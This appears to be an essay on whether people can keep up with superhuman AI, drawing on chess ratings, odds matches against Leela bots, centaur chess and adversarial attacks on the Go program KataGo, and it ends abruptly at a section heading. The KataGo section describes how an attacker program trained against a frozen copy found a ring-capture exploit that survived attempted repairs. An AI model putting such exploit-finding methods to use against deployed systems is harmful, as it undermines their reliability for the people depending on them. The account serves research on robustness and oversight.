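# Can people keep up with superhuman AI? The evidence from chess, and what cognitive augmentation would do to identity and agency

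## What would keeping up with a superhuman system mean, and why look at chess?

A superhuman system is a machine that outperforms the best people at a given task, even a narrow one. Pocket calculators have been superhuman at long division for half a century, and chess engines (programs that evaluate positions and choose moves) have been superhuman at chess for about twenty years. A superintelligence would far outperform the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, want to know whether people could keep up with such a system. But "keeping up" can mean at least four things.

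The most literal way to keep up is to win, by doing the same task better than the machine at least some of the time. A more modest goal is to contribute something, so that person and machine together do better than the machine alone. A third is to judge the machine's work, which requires telling good work from bad and acting on the difference, but not being able to do the work oneself. This is roughly what AI researchers mean by oversight, which is checking a system's work and being able to correct or stop it. Finally, a person might try to become more like the machine through cognitive augmentation, which means raising a person's mental abilities with drugs, genetics, implants or closely coupled software. (Much of the literature says "enhancement" instead.) The four come up below in that order.

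They need separating because we can infer little about the others from failure at one. Suppose a player loses every game to an engine. If the engine shows a forced checkmate in four moves, the player might never have found it, but can play through the replies on a board and confirm that it works. If the engine instead chooses a quiet rook move whose point only emerges twenty moves later, the same player has little to go on except trust. Augmentation is different because it changes the person and leaves the task alone. It raises the questions of whether the augmented person is still the same person and who is really doing the thinking.

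### What a gap of 800 points means

For the first of the four, winning, chess supplies a number. Players carry an Elo rating, after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised the system. It is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score between the players. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. The weaker player's expected score per game is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

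The gap is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. The formula gives the weaker player an expected score of one half when there is no gap and 1/11, about 9%, when the gap is 400 points. The ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's grows tenfold with each further 400 rating points.

Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives the highest rating any person has reached as 2,882, by Magnus Carlsen of Norway, and puts the best engines above 3,600. If we assume a round figure of 3,700 for a top engine in 2026, the gap is 818 points. Carlsen's expected score at his peak would then be 1/(1 + 10^(818/400)), or about 0.9%, which is a little under one point in a match of 100 games. He could score one point without winning a game, by drawing two and losing 98.

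The engine's lead over Carlsen is about as large as Carlsen's lead over a good club player. Subtracting the same 818 points from Carlsen's record rating leaves 2,064, somewhat above the 1,800 that Stafford gives for a strong club player.

0.9% is small but not zero, and people do get this wrong. At a gap of 700 points, the formula gives the weaker side 1.7%, or nearly two points in 100 games. But De Billoëz (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, took any gap above 700 points to mean that the weaker side has no chance, even over 100 games.

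The 0.9% is uncertain because people earn their ratings against people, while engines earn theirs against other engines. Ratings only compare players within the same pool, as the free chess site Lichess explains. The same engine can therefore have very different ratings on different lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), which reports one volunteer group's tests, rates the engine Stockfish 18 at 3,829 in a variant with 324 shuffled starting positions and at 4,093 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces more freely. This doesn't mean Stockfish is 264 points better at Fischer random, because the two lists include different engines and use different anchors.

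Even for ordinary chess, ratings differ between lists. CCRL (2026), from the same group, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792 on its May blitz list, which is based on nearly two million games between programs. Schüle (2026), in a February update from the rival group *CEGT*, rated the newer Stockfish 18 at only 3,612, running on one processor instead of eight and with more time. These ratings imply that Carlsen, at his record rating, would have an expected score of about 0.5% against Stockfish 17.1 and about 1.5% against Stockfish 18.

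An experiment by John Kominek, a hobbyist who joined De Billoëz's thread, shows how wrong ratings can be when pools of players don't play each other. He tested several versions of Stockfish, repeatedly doubling the number of positions they could search per move. Up to about 262,000 positions, every version played the others. Above that, each version played only weaker or stronger settings of itself. The old versions 10 and 11 ended up rated above 4,000, while the newer versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off around 3,600. Yet Kominek had no doubt that version 15.1 would easily beat version 10 if both could search the same number of positions. The ratings came out in the wrong order because no games between versions linked the upper parts of the scale. Comparisons between today's engines and today's grandmasters have a similar weakness, because very few games link the two. De Billoëz wanted engines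 to play people again to settle the matter. Kominek liked the idea but thought someone would have to put up a lot of prize money.

When testers could compare engine ratings with human ones, they found errors in both directions. SSDF, a Swedish testing group, cut all its engine ratings by 100 points in 2000 because the top of its list looked too high next to human players. In a 2020 TalkChess thread, *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Kaufman asked which engine list was closer to human ratings. The programmer Ed Schröder replied that in 2001 his engine Rebel Century had drawn a four-game match with Loek van Wely, a grandmaster rated 2,714. One list rated that engine 2,543 and the other 2,379. Four games are too few to prove much, but if the result was roughly representative, both lists were far too low.

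If the true gap is 300 points smaller than 818, Carlsen's expected score rises to about 5%. If it is 300 points larger, his score falls to about 0.2%. The 0.9% figure is therefore only a rough estimate, but no plausible correction would bring a person close to an even score.

### How the gap opened

For decades, the best human players were stronger than any chess computer. In 1985 Garry Kasparov, soon to be world champion, played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. In 1989, as champion, he won both games of a match against Deep Thought, the strongest chess computer of its day. He later played two famous matches against its successor, the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue.

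Running the Elo formula backwards converts a match score into a rating lead, so the crossover can be tracked in the same units as before.

| Year | Match | Machine's score | Machine's implied lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Deep Blue v. Kasparov | 2–4 | −120 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue v. Kasparov | 3½–2½ | +58 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz v. Vladimir Kramnik | 4–4 | 0 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior v. Kasparov | 3–3 | 0 |
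| 2005 | Hydra v. Michael Adams | 5½–½ | +417 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz v. Kramnik | 4–2 | +120 |

These matches lasted six or eight games, so each lead is a very rough estimate. In 2006 Kramnik, then world champion, overlooked a threat of checkmate in one move in an even position. If he had seen it and drawn the game, the machine's lead would have been 58 points, the same as Deep Blue's.

The conditions mattered too. In 1997 IBM's team could study hundreds of Kasparov's games, but he could not see Deep Blue's recent ones. He suspected that people had intervened during play, which IBM denied, and the company turned down a rematch and dismantled the machine. In 2002 the conditions favoured Kramnik, who had practised for months against a copy of the program and could adjourn long games overnight and use it to analyse the position. The 1997 match is therefore weak evidence that machines had pulled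 ahead, and rough parity from 1997 to about 2003 is a better reading. At a 1997 tournament in The Hague, for example, fifty computers beat fifty people by only 151½ points to 148½.

Parity didn't last. The last known win by a person against a top engine under normal tournament conditions came on 21 November 2005, when Ruslan Ponomariov, a former world champion of FIDE, the international chess federation, beat Fritz. After Kramnik's defeat a year later, the computer scientist Monty Newborn said of further matches that "the science is done", and serious matches on equal terms stopped. Most notable contests since then have been handicap games, which are a separate test.

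Faster hardware explains only part of what came next. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions per second. In 2009 a program running on a mobile phone, searching fewer than 20,000 per second, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. Its performance rating, the Elo rating implied by its results in that event, was 2,898. Programmers had found much better ways to choose which positions to search and to evaluate them.

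Until then, programmers had mostly handwritten the rules that chess programs used to evaluate positions, assigning values to features such as a pawn or an exposed king. In December 2017, the AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which instead used a neural network and learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. An open-source project, Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), adopted the same approach. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), it became the first program rated above 3,600 on the Swedish list, with 3,610 after 297 games.

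Stockfish added a small neural network to its fast search in version 12, released in September 2020. The Computer Chess Index (2026), which rates each release at several speeds of play, records a gain of 168 points over version 11 at the fastest setting and 90 points at the slowest. Lichess reported that version 16.1 dropped the hand-written evaluation entirely. By version 18, in January 2026, the engine had gained another 227 points at the fastest setting and 135 at the slowest since version 12.

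Engine ratings are still rising, though more slowly. The Stockfish developers claim a gain of up to 44 points for version 19 over version 18. CCRL was only beginning to test version 19 in early September 2026, so the rating lists did not yet reflect it. Other engines are close behind. In April 2026 Stockfish won the final of TCEC, the main engine championship, by 59 to 41. *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Uski, 2026) lists it as the winner of every final since season 17.

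The top human rating has hardly changed. Kasparov was rated 2,795 when he lost to Deep Blue. In May 2026 Carlsen led the world with 2,840, according to *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026). That is a difference of 45 points in 29 years, though ratings from different decades are hard to compare. At 2,840, Carlsen's expected score against an engine rated 3,700 is 0.7%.

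### Why chess is useful evidence

Few other fields have had superhuman machines for as long as chess, and none has recorded its results as carefully. A chess game ends in an undisputed win, draw or loss, whereas in medicine or investment a good decision can turn out badly, and it may take years to find out.

The record also covers the whole period in which machines overtook people, from programs that amateurs could beat, through the years of parity, to the present gap. Engines can grade old games move by move, so researchers can measure how well people played long before engines existed. Stafford describes one study that did this for 125 years of professional tournaments. Amateur games are plentiful too. To build its collection of chess puzzles, Lichess searched 600 million games that engines had already analysed, which took more than 100 years of processor time.

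Chess may be most useful for studying oversight because an experimenter can set the gap in strength between a judge and an advisor. Kominek's doubling budgets are one way to do this, since the same engine plays better or worse depending on how many positions it may search. A researcher can pair a judge with an advisor 200 or 800 points stronger and repeat the trial thousands of times. The researcher can then use a still stronger engine to check whether the advice was sound, with good though imperfect reliability. For positions with only a few pieces left, complete tables give the exact answer.

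An Elo gap, however, only predicts who wins. It wasn't designed to measure whether a person can improve an engine's play or catch its mistakes, so those abilities need their own tests. Chess is also a closed game with fixed rules, so it takes a separate argument to show how much of its lesson applies to work where people dispute the rules and the goal.

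## Can a much weaker player still win, given a head start or a flaw to exploit?

The Elo formula assumes that both players start level. Badly mismatched players often play at odds, with the stronger player starting without one or more pieces. We can vary the odds to measure how big a head start a person needs against a machine that would otherwise win nearly every game. That head start has changed a lot since 2023, because programmers have begun building engines designed to give odds.

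### The case that material beats skill

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1,100, played Stockfish 14 at the strongest setting on Lichess, with various pieces missing from the engine's side. From a level start, a player with that rating has roughly one chance in 1.3 million of beating the engine. With an extra queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. With two extra bishops, the score was about even. With an extra rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to win. With only an extra knight, titotal lost every game.

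titotal's method was to avoid big blunders and trade pieces whenever possible. On the usual scale, a queen counts for 9 points, a rook for 5, a bishop or knight for 3 and a pawn for 1. A player with an extra queen starts with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. If the players trade off all the bishops and knights, the lead grows to 27 against 18, or 50%, and the engine has fewer pieces left to set traps with. The extra rook helped less than its 5 points suggest, because a rook starts in the corner and usually joins the game late, so titotal had to survive the opening on nearly equal terms.

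titotal was answering an argument about AI risk, which holds that nobody can expect to beat a far more intelligent opponent, so there is no point in working out how the fight would go. The same reasoning would imply that Stockfish must beat an amateur even without its queen, and it didn't. titotal concluded that some imbalance of resources will always be too large for intelligence to overcome.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, reached a similar conclusion by arithmetic. It put AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 Elo points, and inferred that AlphaZero would play at about 1,500 without its queen. A grandmaster rated 2,500 should then beat it easily. (This counts the queen as ten pawns. At the usual nine, the estimate would be 1,700, which makes little difference.)

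But nobody had designed Stockfish or AlphaZero to play without a queen.

### Why ordinary engines are bad at giving odds

Stockfish looks for the move that leaves it best off if the opponent always finds the best reply. This makes sense against another engine. But an engine that starts without its queen loses to perfect play whatever it does, so it tends to choose the move that would lose most slowly against such play. It may trade pieces to avoid a small further loss, which is what a person with an extra queen wants. It also rejects any trap it can refute, even if most people would fall into it.

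titotal suspected as much after the rook games, and remarked that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish here, because a person can pick the traps that a particular opponent is likely to miss.

A position from an old game by Kaissa, a Soviet chess program of the 1970s, shows the difference. It was discussed in the TalkChess thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (Kaufman, 2024). Black is in check and has two moves to consider. One gives away a rook, and the other, a king move, allows a forced checkmate that starts with a sacrifice. Forum regular Uri Blass tried the position on the engine Komodo Dragon, which gave away the rook, as Kaissa had done. In the same thread, Brunetti (2024) asked why the king move was any better, since both moves lose.

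Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster, replied that anyone would take the free rook, while even a grandmaster might miss the checkmate. He argued that when two moves both lose against perfect play, the better move is the one more likely to save the game against the actual opponent. A 1% chance is better than a 0.001% chance, even though both would be zero against a perfect opponent.

### Building an engine that expects mistakes

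The Leela odds bots apply this idea to a whole game. They are versions of the engine Lc0 that anyone can play against on Lichess. Kaufman runs them on his home computers, tunes their settings and maintains their openings, while other volunteers do the programming and train the networks.

The volunteers began with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine estimate its chances as if the opponent were weaker. An engine with high contempt avoids simple positions because its estimates assume it will outplay the opponent later. According to Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, the engine keeps up the tension and often sacrifices another pawn or two to create winning chances, even though this makes its position objectively worse. Over one month the knight-odds bot, playing without its queenside knight, scored 92% in 1,123 games against opponents rated 2,389 on average.

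Contempt worked less well when more pieces were missing. The volunteers were still using ordinary networks, which handled such positions badly. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, the network seemed to play as if the missing bishops were still on the board, and it neglected the weaknesses their absence caused.

The volunteers then retrained the network using knight-odds games between the contempt version and an engine that imitates strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). From such games, a network can learn how a position tends to turn out against a fallible opponent. It can then give an objectively lost position a high value if strong players usually mishandle it.

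The bots played better as they searched more positions, but past a certain point they got worse. Their operators so capped the search at around 800 positions per move for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) explains why searching more made the bots worse and how to fix it.

Lc0 builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. At each point in the tree it follows the move with the highest value of:

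Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result the move has produced so far, for the side whose turn it is. P is the probability the network gave the move before any search. N is the number of times the search has passed through the position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant. The second term makes the search try promising moves it has barely explored. As visits increase, Q counts for more and the search concentrates on the move with the best average result.

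The same rule causes trouble when it applies to the opponent's moves. Suppose the engine considers a trap with only one good answer. A short search may miss that answer, so the trap looks attractive. A longer search finds it and evaluates the trap as if the opponent will always play it, so the engine drops the trap. With enough search, an odds bot starts to play like an ordinary engine again.

Joshi's remedy changes only how the search handles the opponent's turns. At each of these positions, the search follows the usual rule for a set number of visits, then fixes how often it picks each reply. For example, if it has tried three replies six times, three times and once, it then picks among them at random with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, even if the third turns out to be the only one that saves the opponent. The simulated opponent therefore keeps making plausible mistakes, however deeply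 the engine searches its own options.

Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Win rate with the ordinary search | Win rate with the new search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Searching beyond 800 positions reduced the engine's wins by more than a quarter with the ordinary search, but its win rate kept rising with the new one. The exact figures apply only to that one opponent, but Joshi also reports that the bots gained about 150 Elo points against people online.

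### What happened in the matches

According to Joshi, before 2023 even the top engines couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2,000 when giving odds. Since then, the Leela bots have played a series of grandmasters. A time limit of 3+2 gives each player three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move.

| Date | Opponent | Missing from Leela's side | Time limit | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
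| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | 5+3 to 3+1 | 3–7 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | knight | 10+5 to 3+2 | 9½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | knight | 60+30 | 3½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | knight | 3+2 | 8½–½ |
| Spring 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | knight | blitz | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3+2 | 9½–4½ |
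| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen, for the opponent's knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

Navara faced the early version, which relied on contempt. Sadler reports that he prepared by playing through more than 250 of the bot's games and wrote himself five rules: keep his king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid creating weaknesses, and watch the clock. Much of this was titotal's method, applied with a grandmaster's technique. Navara won six games, drew two and lost two, even though he shortened the time limit as the match went on to give the bot a better chance.

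Within months, the retrained network was doing much better. It played Lenderman, also a grandmaster, and won 14 games, drew two and lost two. That match was unofficial, but in official knight-odds matches against grandmasters at that speed, the best record by any engine had been Komodo Dragon's combined three wins, eight draws and ten losses.

Liang is a better comparison because his rating was almost the same as Navara's. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that, at 3+2, Navara scored 4½ out of 6 against the old version and Liang scored 2 out of 10 against the new one. By the Elo formula, these scores imply that Navara was about 190 points stronger than the old version under those conditions, and Liang about 240 points weaker than the new one. The bot had apparently gained over 400 points in nine months with the same handicap. Sixteen games are too few for a precise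 figure, but later results at knight odds also suggest that the bot had become much stronger. Caruana, then second in the world, managed one draw in nine games, according to Kaufman's posts in the thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reported that Nakamura lost 14–2.

Nakamura then played with an extra rook. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura won two games, drew five and lost seven, and that he had expected the bigger handicap to help him more. He also had the advantage of moving first in eight of the 14 games. The bot ran on a faster graphics card than in the earlier match, though Kaufman thought this made only a small difference.

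Even an extra queen isn't always enough for a person to win when the clock is short. At one minute per player with no added time, the queen-odds bot scored 81% (338 wins, 50 draws and 58 losses) against players rated above 3,000 for such games on Lichess, where ratings run much higher than FIDE's. Nakamura drew his match with it at a similarly fast speed. In longer blitz games, Kaufman says, a person needs to be close to the strength of an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even. A typical international master is rated about 2,400.

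The forum estimate of 1,500 was therefore about 900 points too low for blitz, if we apply it to an engine built to play without its queen. But it was right that a 2,500-rated grandmaster should still beat an engine without a queen, given a little more time. The strongest players needed only one extra second per move, or two minutes at the start instead of one, to win more games than they lost.

titotal's result fares worse. Leela Chess Zero put the queen-odds bot's strength at between 2,000 and 2,700, depending on the time limit, before the search improved. Even against a rating of 2,000, titotal's Lichess rating of 1,600 for longer games implies an expected score of only 9%, instead of the roughly 90% achieved against Stockfish. An amateur can beat a strong engine that is a queen down, provided the engine doesn't know how to play a queen down.

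### How much time and accuracy a person needs

Extra thinking time makes a large difference for the human player. Liang's match began at 10+5 (ten minutes each, plus five seconds per move), and the rules in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Awonder Liang* (2024) let the players change the time limit after each pair of games. He lost six games and drew four at 3+2, but won one and drew three of the four slower games. The bot's search is capped, so it moves almost instantly at either speed, and longer games help only the person.

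Benjamin's match gives the same impression at an even slower time control. He was rated 2,473 at the time, more than 200 points below Liang, and had helped IBM prepare Deep Blue for the 1997 match against Kasparov. With an hour per game and 30 seconds added per move, he won the first two games, lost one and drew five. After the first day, Kaufman raised the bot's search limit from 20,000 positions to 30,000. The bot did better than Benjamin in the remaining games, though Kaufman acknowledged that this might be a coincidence.

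The largest test at slow speed took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 38 games, 31 of them at rook odds, with prize money for every human win or draw. The rook-odds players were rated 1,900 to 2,463, and each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. They played together in a chess club so the organisers could rule out cheating. The bot played at blitz speed, in up to 12 games at once, on a single graphics card. It won 18 of the rook-odds games, drew eight and lost five, for a performance rating of 2,321. Its true performance may be somewhat higher, because many of its opponents were teenagers or young adults, whose ratings often lag behind their real strength.

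Kaufman compared this with the rook-odds bot's blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50. The bot won 39, drew 11 and lost nine against opponents with an average rating of 2,714, for a performance rating of 2,909. The two results differ by about 600 Elo points, while he puts the usual gap between blitz and classical play at about 500. He suggests that odds make thinking time even more valuable.

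The 600-point figure may be too high, though, because the opponents in the two samples were so different. The bot's performance in Jerusalem rose with the strength of its opponents, reaching 2,417 against players rated 2,150 or above. Kaufman explains that the bot treats every opponent as strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so when it is still behind it often allows a draw by repetition, which weaker players take instead of playing on as stronger ones do. If we use 2,417 as the classical figure, the gap shrinks to 492 points, which is no more than usual.

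Accuracy also mattered. Lichess scores it by comparing a player's moves with an engine's choices. Nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with less than 97%, partly because a won game naturally contains few serious mistakes. Some players drew with as much as 94%, and some lost with 90 to 92%, even though they started a rook ahead and chose good moves nearly all the time. The bot kept the position complicated and gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious error by the player made the game close, and it usually won from there.

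The queen-for-knight challenge of March 2026, in which Leela starts without its queen and the opponent without a knight, shows how much a weaker player's chances depend on having a few seconds to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) announced a $300 prize for the first titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. After the first 300 games, played at three minutes or the equivalent, the bot was scoring over 86%. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move, and the bot's performance fell by more than 100 Elo points, though the players had also gained experience by then.

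Several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2,700, finally won by 20 to 14 after losing the first day. He credited his practice in one-minute games against the full queen-odds bot. The runner-up, the international master Felix Xie, scored 25 out of 57. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, which explains why one second per move mattered so much.

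For classical chess, Kaufman estimates that an even match needs a player rated about 2,400 at rook odds and about 2,600 at knight odds. He adds about 100 points if the players get only 45 minutes instead of 90. The rook estimate is supported by 31 games and agrees with the bot's results against the stronger players in Jerusalem. The knight estimate is less well supported. Benjamin narrowly won his match despite being rated only 2,473, and although the bot has improved since, the Jerusalem event included only two games at knight odds, both won by Leela. Kaufman runs and tunes the bots, so he has an interest in their looking strong, but the games are public and anyone can recalculate the scores.

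We can use these estimates to calculate what a piece is worth in Elo points. Against an engine rated 3,700, a player rated 2,400 would expect to score about one point in 1,800 games from a level start. With an extra rook, the same player would expect to score one point in two games. The rook is therefore worth about 1,300 Elo points to that player. By the same reasoning, a knight is worth about 1,100 to a player rated 2,600.

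Weaker players gain less from the same extra piece. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, put a knight at around 1,000 rating points for an international master, about 600 for a club player rated 1,800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. Players who lose pieces by accident every few moves can't hold on to an extra knight for long.

### Blocked positions

A weaker player might also win from a level start by finding something the machine does badly. In chess, the best-known weakness is the fortress, a position in which one side has far more material but no way to break through. A person can often see at a glance that every entry point is closed. An engine that counts material and searches move by move may keep scoring the position as winning, because no line within its search lowers the score.

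The Spectator gives an example from April 2025 in which Stockfish, playing Lc0, rated its position as practically winning. Lc0 then gave up its queen and set up a fortress that Stockfish's queen and rooks couldn't enter. Stockfish manoeuvred for dozens of moves and sacrificed a rook to try to break in, but the game ended in a draw after 132 moves. The Hungarian player László Hazai used the same idea in a junior tournament in 1970, when he gave up his queen for a knight, sealed the position with his pawns, and drew.

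Pablo Restrepo, a player from Colombia with a Lichess rating of about 2,080, systematically aims for blocked positions. In ten blitz games against the queen-for-knight bot he drew nine and lost one, according to his own posts in the thread where Brunetti asked about Kaissa. Many titled players did worse in the later challenge. Against the rook-odds bot, he drew his first three games, one of which lasted 125 moves, by locking the pawns together and moving his pieces back and forth. Over 14 games he drew five and lost nine.

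These draws are weaker evidence than they look. A bot that starts a rook or more behind will repeat moves, as in Jerusalem, so Restrepo was often getting a draw that its settings already allowed. He also won none of the 24 games, despite his extra material. Locking the position removes both the engine's chances to set traps and the person's chances to win. The bots benefit from this, and the queen-for-knight bot often played for closed positions in which its opponents couldn't see how to make progress without giving material back.

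### The hole in superhuman Go

The clearest case of people beating a superhuman system on equal terms comes from Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a connected group is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues (2023) trained a second program that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games while KataGo was searching deeply enough to play at a superhuman level.

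The attacking program had learned only how to beat KataGo. It was bad at Go in general, so amateurs could beat it. The researchers trained it by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. Much like the odds bots, it looks for moves that work against a particular kind of opponent and ignores how a perfect player would answer. Joshi also notes that his search method resembles adversarial training, in which a system trains against opponents that seek out its weaknesses.

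To win, the attacker makes a small group of stones that can't be captured and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a large ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo keeps treating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses the whole ring at once. A competent human player would normally notice the danger much earlier.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the attacking program's games and learned to use its strategy himself. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without computer help during play. He was a much weaker player than the bot, but he needed no extra stones to win. People had played strong Go programs for years without turning this weakness into a reliable way to win, until a computer search with a copy of KataGo to practise on found the strategy Pelrine used.

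The flaw has been hard to repair. KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training, which helped against the original attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair and two others. One was to repeatedly train a new attacker and then retrain the defending program against it. The other was to replace KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. The new attacker won 91% of games against KataGo's own repaired network from December 2023. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

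The repairs had thus blocked particular versions of the strategy without removing the underlying weakness. It is still unclear whether KataGo's 2026 networks have removed it. To show that they have, someone would need to train new attackers against the current network and find that they keep losing. Wins against the old attackers wouldn't be enough, since some of the failed defences could beat them too.

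## Does a person add anything to a strong engine?

Pelrine's wins over KataGo suggest that a weaker player who knows where a program goes wrong could also play on its side and take over at those moments. Chess players tried such teams of a person and an engine, called centaurs, for about a decade. For some of that time, the best centaurs apparently beat both the best people and the best engines.

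### How two amateurs won in 2005

The idea came from Kasparov, who describes its aim in *The chess master and the computer* (2010) as "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". In his version, advanced chess, two grandmasters played each other and each could consult a computer during the game. After a game against Viswanathan Anand, he said a computer would have let him check a certain pawn advance within five minutes and given him the confidence to play it. The player would still come up with the idea, and use the computer to check the details.

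In the first match, at León in Spain in 1998, he only drew 3–3 with the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, who made good use of the program Fritz in defence, according to ChessBase's *The Sunday treat*. When both players have a program to catch their tactical mistakes, the one who normally makes fewer loses part of his advantage.

Freestyle chess went further and let people use any help they liked. Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online freestyle tournaments, open to single players, teams and engines running unattended. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors, failed to reach the quarter-finals of the first tournament. This was a surprise, as Hydra won its match against Adams that same year. Another engine did reach the quarter-finals without human help, but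 a grandmaster with a weaker machine then "completely outclassed" it, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

The bigger surprise was the winning team, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their American ratings as 1,685 and 1,398. In the final they won 2½–1½ against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also used computers and worked with a colleague rated above 2,600. Some grandmasters in the event were rated 1,000 points higher than the winners. Without computers, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent has an expected score of 0.3%.

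According to *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Collins's review of Kasparov's later book, Kasparov concluded from this that a weak player with a machine and a better process is superior to a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Kasparov also thought such a team superior to a strong computer playing alone.

One tournament, decided by a four-game final, can't establish a rule like that. But the result was probably more than luck, because Cramton qualified for another freestyle final in 2008, when ChessBase listed him eighth among the qualifiers. Some broader evidence also suggests that playing strength mattered little. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) cites an analysis by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, who found no relationship between players' results in ordinary tournaments and their results as centaurs. This supports the part of Kasparov's claim about weak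 players. It doesn't show what made the difference instead, and Krakowski and colleagues could only suggest technical skills such as data analysis or configuring the engines.

### What the person did, and why it stopped helping

Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers, mostly running the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move they listed candidates, usually three or fewer, based on their own experience or the engines' agreement. Each then analysed different candidates. When one found a strong continuation, they examined it together and compared the engines' evaluations.

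They also prepared openings. Before the final, Stephen had tested one opening in hundreds of games on ChessBase's server, and he guessed correctly that Dobrov would play into its main line. On move 16 Stephen's team made a pawn advance he had found months earlier in a correspondence game. By then they had two minutes more on the clock than they had started with, while Dobrov had used about six minutes.

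On move 23 nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move. The amateurs moved their queen instead, reasoning that Dobrov would have to misplace his own queen before he could advance in the centre. Four moves later Fritz still rated Dobrov's position slightly better. By move 34 almost any engine showed that the amateurs were winning.

Their third contribution was knowing how each engine misjudged certain positions. They said they could overcome the horizon effect, which they considered the main weakness of chess programs. An engine searches only a limited number of moves ahead, so it can miss a threat that takes effect just beyond that limit.

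All three contributions have lost most of their value. Opening research is now largely automatic. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) lists a public record of positions that users' computers have analysed and a Chinese database that evaluates opening moves with a neural network. An opponent with these tools would have had a good chance of finding an answer to Stephen's pawn advance before the game. The horizon effect also matters less because engines search further and their networks recognise long-term features that handwritten rules did not capture.

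Comparing engines helps most when they are about equally strong and make different mistakes. If one is much stronger, a team usually does better by always following it. By the later freestyle events, many teams were using versions of Rybka, so they had less to compare. Several of the 2008 finalists had links to Rybka, including Kaufman, who now runs the Leela odds bots.

A player who remains good at spotting an engine's mistakes can still become a burden as the engine improves, because the mistakes get rarer. Suppose a player objects to 80% of an engine's bad moves, but also to 5% of its good ones. If one move in ten is bad, 64% of the objections are correct. If only one in a hundred is bad, 14% are correct, and acting on every objection replaces about six good moves for each bad one. This could still help if the bad moves were disastrous and replacing good moves did little harm, but the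 player would need to know that this was the case.

Engines were already catching up during the freestyle years. In June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Shoresh and Loewenstein say that centaurs still consistently took first place across the series.

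### Did centaurs play better moves?

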